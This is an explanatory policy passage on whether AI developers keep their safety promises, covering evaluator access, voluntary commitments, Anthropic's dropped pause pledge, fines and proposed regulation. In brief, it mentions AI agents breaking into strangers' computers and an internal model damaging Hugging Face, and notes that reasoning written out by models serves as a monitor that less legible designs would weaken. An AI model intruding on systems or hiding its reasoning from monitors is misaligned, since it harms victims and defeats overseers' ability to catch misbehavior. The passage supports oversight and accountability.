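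In April 2024, OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks, at least one of them from a safety team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking. Any company with valuable secrets will sometimes fire people over leaks, so two such episodes do not prove that OpenAI was targeting safety staff.

Whichever account is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees, because staff who don't know what is allowed may avoid outside researchers altogether. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and it is unknown how many people feel this way. The three had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut off METR. The November agreement suggests that it has not, at least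 for now.

### Should model designs stay secret from evaluators?

Developers have good reason to guard their designs, because a rival that learned how a leading model works could save a great deal of time and money. Companies told Reuters they worried that evaluators would take such information to competitors. Evaluators can also be easier to hack than the companies they visit. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

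A leak could also make AI less safe. If a new design performs better but reveals less of a model's reasoning, publicizing it might encourage other developers to copy it. OpenAI's chief scientist raised this concern after The Information's story.

But a model's design can itself be the shortcut. Investigators relied on agents' written reasoning to understand the Hugging Face attack. If a company switched to a model that wrote down less of its reasoning, it would gain speed or skill but lose one of its best ways of catching misbehavior. Evaluators who know nothing about the design might learn of the change only after the company had built its products around it. This gap is not unique to OpenAI. Anthropic's agreement with METR also allows redactions about architecture, and Anthropic tells its staff not to share such details with METR.

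Evaluators could learn a lot without seeing a new model's design. They could test whether it solves, with almost no written reasoning, the same problems its predecessor solved only by writing out pages. If it did, that would show the model was doing more of its reasoning without writing it down, but not why. If the reason mattered, one or two evaluators could read the design documents in the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement, one of the arrangements Brundage and colleagues suggest.

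A leaked design mostly hurts the company, while much of the harm from an undetected shortcut falls on other people, so the company has reason to keep more secret than the public would want. Korbak has called for clear rules on what staff may tell an evaluator. A developer would give up very little secrecy under such rules, and it would be easier to tell whether an employee was leaking information or doing their job.

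## What does it cost an AI developer to break a safety promise?

Evaluators and employees may reveal that a developer broke a safety promise, but that deters the company only if being found out has serious consequences. So far the consequences have usually been minor. Several leading developers have weakened their promises without any obvious penalty, and the maximum fine for one violation of California's AI safety law is about eight minutes of OpenAI's revenue. European fines could be far larger.

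### Did companies keep their promises to governments?

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting the results of safety evaluations. The agreement had no penalties and made nobody responsible for checking compliance.

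*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers independently answered each question for each of the 16 companies, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Anthropic second with 80, while Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, got 13.

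All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only Anthropic had said it had a program for detecting insiders who might steal a model. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17 percent on it, and 11 scored zero.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the scores measure published evidence and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But no one else reading the same documents could distinguish a company with excellent secret defenses from one with none.

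High scores can mislead too. Companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images even if they made no models that produced either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether companies had done anything because of the commitments. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent, perhaps because the commitments described what the first group was already doing.

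Companies made a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to decide what level of risk was intolerable and publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below that level. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to 20.

The signatories had until the next summit, in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not done everything they promised. Later that year, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a framework.

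Anyone with an internet connection could see that these companies had missed the deadline, but the agreement attached no cost to missing it.

### What do safety frameworks commit companies to?

Most of the frameworks that companies did publish would be hard to break because they promise so little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

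These are low marks from strict graders. Most of the graders work at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, and one was the lead author of the paper that supplied the standard. But a company that copied the best feature of every rival's framework would have scored 54 percent, so impossible demands alone do not explain the low marks.

Some of the best features came from companies that do not build the most capable models. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, promised a yearly outside audit of its compliance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may promise more because they face less pressure to follow through. A company that is nowhere near building a very dangerous model gives up little by promising to pause before building one.

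Most frameworks describe pausing with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate." All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could check. A company that promises only to keep risk at an acceptable level can release a dangerous model and then say it considered the risk acceptable.

Companies can also rewrite the promise. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August its framework said only that the company "may" show outside experts unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's revised framework lets it justify releasing a model by arguing that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors have already created. Neither company clearly explained the changes, though their internal practices may have stayed the same or even improved.

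Like Google DeepMind, Meta measured its risk against competitors. Its threshold applied only if its model "uniquely" made some catastrophe possible. If every company does this, one company that lowers its standards lowers everyone else's without anyone breaking a promise. NASA's engineers similarly moved their limits by judging new booster damage against the damage they had already accepted.

### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

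Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic pledged to pause development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The company dropped that pledge in version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026.

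Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its models had become good enough to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory study to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

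Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards it expected to need were probably beyond any single company. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organization, said that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible."

Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused while others carried on, less careful companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI. The two manufacturers who both skipped their tests faced the same problem. The argument may well be right, but it is convenient, because it would excuse almost any weakening of the policy as long as one serious rival was less careful.

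A better reason, which gets less attention, is that the old policy discouraged honesty. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Outsiders would have found it hard to detect a failure to declare, because the tests were ambiguous and Anthropic interpreted them. A strict promise can therefore encourage a hidden shortcut if the company that made it also decides when it applies.

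Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards and says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor whose safeguards are more effective at a similar cost. The most demanding safeguards have become recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding," and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If the company decides that models used only by its staff add significant risk, the reports cover those too. An outside expert has to review a report only in narrow circumstances.

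The old pledge may never have been as firm as it sounded. From its second version, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its commitments. He concedes that people could easily have thought the policy was binding, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. One reader replied to the post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

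### What did the change cost Anthropic?

Anthropic got some credit for announcing the change and explaining it at length. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later." Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it as better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

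They still think something was lost, because if Anthropic had paused, everyone would have understood that it considered the danger serious, and governments might have responded. A report that finds the risk unacceptably high and then explains why the company is going ahead will not have the same effect. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Everybody knew about the change, so it is a useful test of what a developer loses by breaking a promise when detection is certain. The best evidence on reputation comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, collected evidence up to June 3 on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area from A to F.

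Reviewers for the 2026 AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. They called this "moving goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. Yet Anthropic still came first with 2.66 out of 4, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a C- in the category on preventing a loss of control over very powerful AI.

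These grades are expert opinions, and the experts were not a random sample. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of them are known for their concerns about advanced AI. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, which probably made them harder to assess. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that publish their models for anyone to download, and argued that models open to independent scrutiny are themselves a safeguard. But a panel this worried about AI should have graded a company that dropped a pledge to pause especially harshly, so Anthropic's first place suggests that its reputation suffered little compared with its rivals'.

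Customers do not seem to have punished Anthropic much either. Reuters, citing a source, reported that the company's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, five months after the change. Revenue might have grown faster if Anthropic had kept the pledge, but any lost sales were too small to notice.

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. Some developers have since made their pledges depend on what competitors do. But Anthropic did not start the trend, as xAI had weakened its framework six months before Anthropic's decision.

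Anthropic has since let METR examine its work more closely than the new policy requires. This arrangement is also voluntary, though it may reassure some people who felt misled in February.

### How large are the fines?

Governments have begun to turn some of these voluntary practices into law:

| Law | Main duties for developers of the most capable models | Maximum fine | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
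| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework that also covers internal use, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027, with registration from November 2026 |
| European Union, AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the code of practice also give regulators a safety framework | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

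Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, SB 315.

California's law matters most for broken promises because it lets the state fine a company for violating its own framework, including promises that were once voluntary. But Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. It is hard to see, for example, how a company could violate a statement that it "may consider" a pause.

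The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to 30 days of testing risks a fine if it stops after 20, while one that commits to "appropriate" testing can stop after five. Anthropic has published a separate document to meet its legal obligations, which may keep the law from applying to the more ambitious goals in its own policy. The state could remove this incentive by setting the minimum content of a framework in detail, but it would then need to know what testing is adequate.

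The American fines are also tiny for companies of this size. OpenAI reportedly takes in nearly $70 billion a year, so a $1 million fine equals about seven and a half minutes of revenue.

Suppose that skipping some tests lets OpenAI release a model a week early, and that this is worth 1 percent (an invented figure) of a week's revenue, or about $13 million. Even if California caught the company every time and imposed the maximum fine, the shortcut would still be profitable unless the state could count it as at least 14 separate violations. The maximum European fine would be $2.1 billion (3 percent of $70 billion), which would deter the same shortcut if the chance of being caught and fined the full amount was above about 0.6 percent.

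Regulators rarely impose the maximum penalty, so the gap between American and European penalties may be smaller in practice. Fines were only part of what Volkswagen and Boeing paid after they were caught, but both had sold defective products to customers who could demand compensation. If an AI developer skips a test it promised to run and nothing goes wrong, its customers have lost little they could sue over.

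### What did companies agree to at the White House?

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board to oversee safety. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding."

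The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments in one way, since an outside auditor could find evidence that a company would not publish. It also addresses gaps in existing frameworks, as many of those that Stelling and colleagues graded lacked both an internal audit and a board committee responsible for risk. Whether the accord helps will depend on who chooses the auditors and what they can see, which also determined whether audits worked in Gujarat. Without a penalty, a company that hired a lenient auditor would face the same consequences as one that missed the Seoul deadline.

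The day after the signing, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, which could in principle cover a company that advertises safety work it does not do. The government could then act on a broken promise without a new AI law. But the FTC would need to show that a statement was misleading, which is easier for "we tested this model for 30 days" than for "we take safety seriously." So the ban, like California's law, may be hardest on the companies that promise the most.

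### Who could order a developer to stop?

A developer can pay a fine and carry on, but an order to stop training or withdraw a model would threaten what it stands to gain. In the fall of 2026, critics attacked Anthropic for a draft federal bill that they said would make such orders too hard to get. Anthropic had been circulating the draft privately, and the podcast host Rob Wiblin describes it.

Under the bill, only the Commerce Secretary could ask for an order to halt training, and only from one federal court in Washington. The government would have to show that the risk was imminent, explain how the model could cause a catastrophe and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would not defer to the government's experts. Any order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its case again to renew it.

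This would be especially difficult if the danger came from a hidden shortcut, because the detailed evidence the government needed might exist only inside the company. The draft would also have barred states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Wiblin says this would have overridden most of the AI safety laws in California, Illinois and New York. Unless federal rules required the same information, outsiders would have learned less about developers while needing more evidence to stop one.

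The draft also listed the power to halt a dangerous model among the powers states would lose. But in the leaked text, this clause was not connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so as written, states would have kept that power. Wiblin suspects the drafters meant to connect it.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defense of the bill. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, admitted that the company could have handled the matter better but blamed poor communication. Anthropic also promised to rewrite the section on state laws to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate whether models have an emergency off switch. Wiblin thinks this would not fix the main problem, which is that states still could not order a developer to stop.

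Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has some reason to limit federal power. Several officials in the Trump administration have been hostile to the company, and they could use the threat of a shutdown to extract political concessions while ignoring dangerous research. A high standard of proof protects against that, but the risk of abuse does not explain why only one official should be able to bring a case. He suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court, which would keep the high standard without letting a single reluctant official block every case.

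### How could a broken promise cost more?

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes that the AI industry police itself under government supervision, on the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerage firms have to join FINRA, which has more than 3,000 members, and their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and can fine them or ban them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can overturn its decisions.

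For AI, Congress would require leading developers to join a similar body, probably built on the Frontier Model Forum, an association that already includes every major American developer except xAI. A new agency would supervise the body. The body could quickly change technical details, such as which tests a model has to take, but the agency could reverse those changes. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, for example, the developer would have to run further tests before releasing it. A developer that skipped them could have its model suspended.

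Suspending a model would cost a developer much more than the current fines. If a model brought in a tenth of OpenAI's revenue (an invented share), losing it for a week would cost about $135 million. Compulsory membership would also stop careful companies from losing customers to rivals that ignore the rules.

The main objection is that the companies would control the body. FINRA has thousands of members, but an AI body might have a dozen. Each would be rich and politically powerful, and the proposal would give each a seat on the board. Thomas answers that independent directors and a determined agency could limit their influence, and that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000. He also argues that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, so a formal process would at least be more open. In a later request for comments, he concedes that many details are still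 unspecified.

The history of other industries suggests that outside inspections and a regulator's support matter. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, at first had no inspectors, while the nuclear institute sent in outside teams and had a regulator's support. An AI body that only wrote rules and collected reports would probably repeat the chemical industry's experience.

Another approach is to require an independent audit and approval before a developer may release a model. The developer would have to show that the model was safe enough, which would reverse the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before the Challenger launch. Developers with weak evidence would face delays, which they would feel far more than a $1 million fine.

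Nobody knows what standard a model should have to meet to pass. Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed its own biological threshold, even with full access and a strong incentive to find out. An auditor in the same position might block nearly every model, or approve models on weak evidence because companies and politicians were pressing for an answer. Supporters can reply that developers would invest much more in better tests if their revenue depended on passing them, but those tests could take years to develop.

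Audits before release also come too late for some dangers. An audit triggered by a release would not have covered the internal model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. Auditors would also have to examine training and internal use, which would require much more access.

Thomas describes a softer version, California's SB 813, a bill still pending in April 2026. It would let private organizations licensed by a state commission verify AI companies, and would give verified companies some protection from lawsuits. Participation would be voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out.

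Liability, by contrast, makes the company pay for harm after it happens. Lawmakers would not have to predict which test matters, and the company would pay more for greater harm. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm its model caused would have a reason to do safety work that no regulator had thought to require.

But a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and the harm may be irreversible by the time a court rules. Compulsory insurance would only partly help. Thomas reports that private insurers offer nuclear plants policies of only $500 million, with the government covering larger losses, whereas a single airliner is insured for $750 million to $2 billion.

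Some supporters of liability would therefore let courts award extra damages for near misses, so that companies pay before a catastrophe. Thomas objects that legislators or judges would first have to define a near miss, and that AI changes faster than they can act. The 2026 break-ins could be a starting point for a definition, since an AI agent entering a stranger's computer without permission is a fairly clear warning. A harder problem is that victims can't sue over a break-in they don't know about, and few of the victims in 2026 are known to have noticed on their own. Large damages for near misses would also give a developer another reason not to search its own records, unless the penalty for failing to look was even larger.
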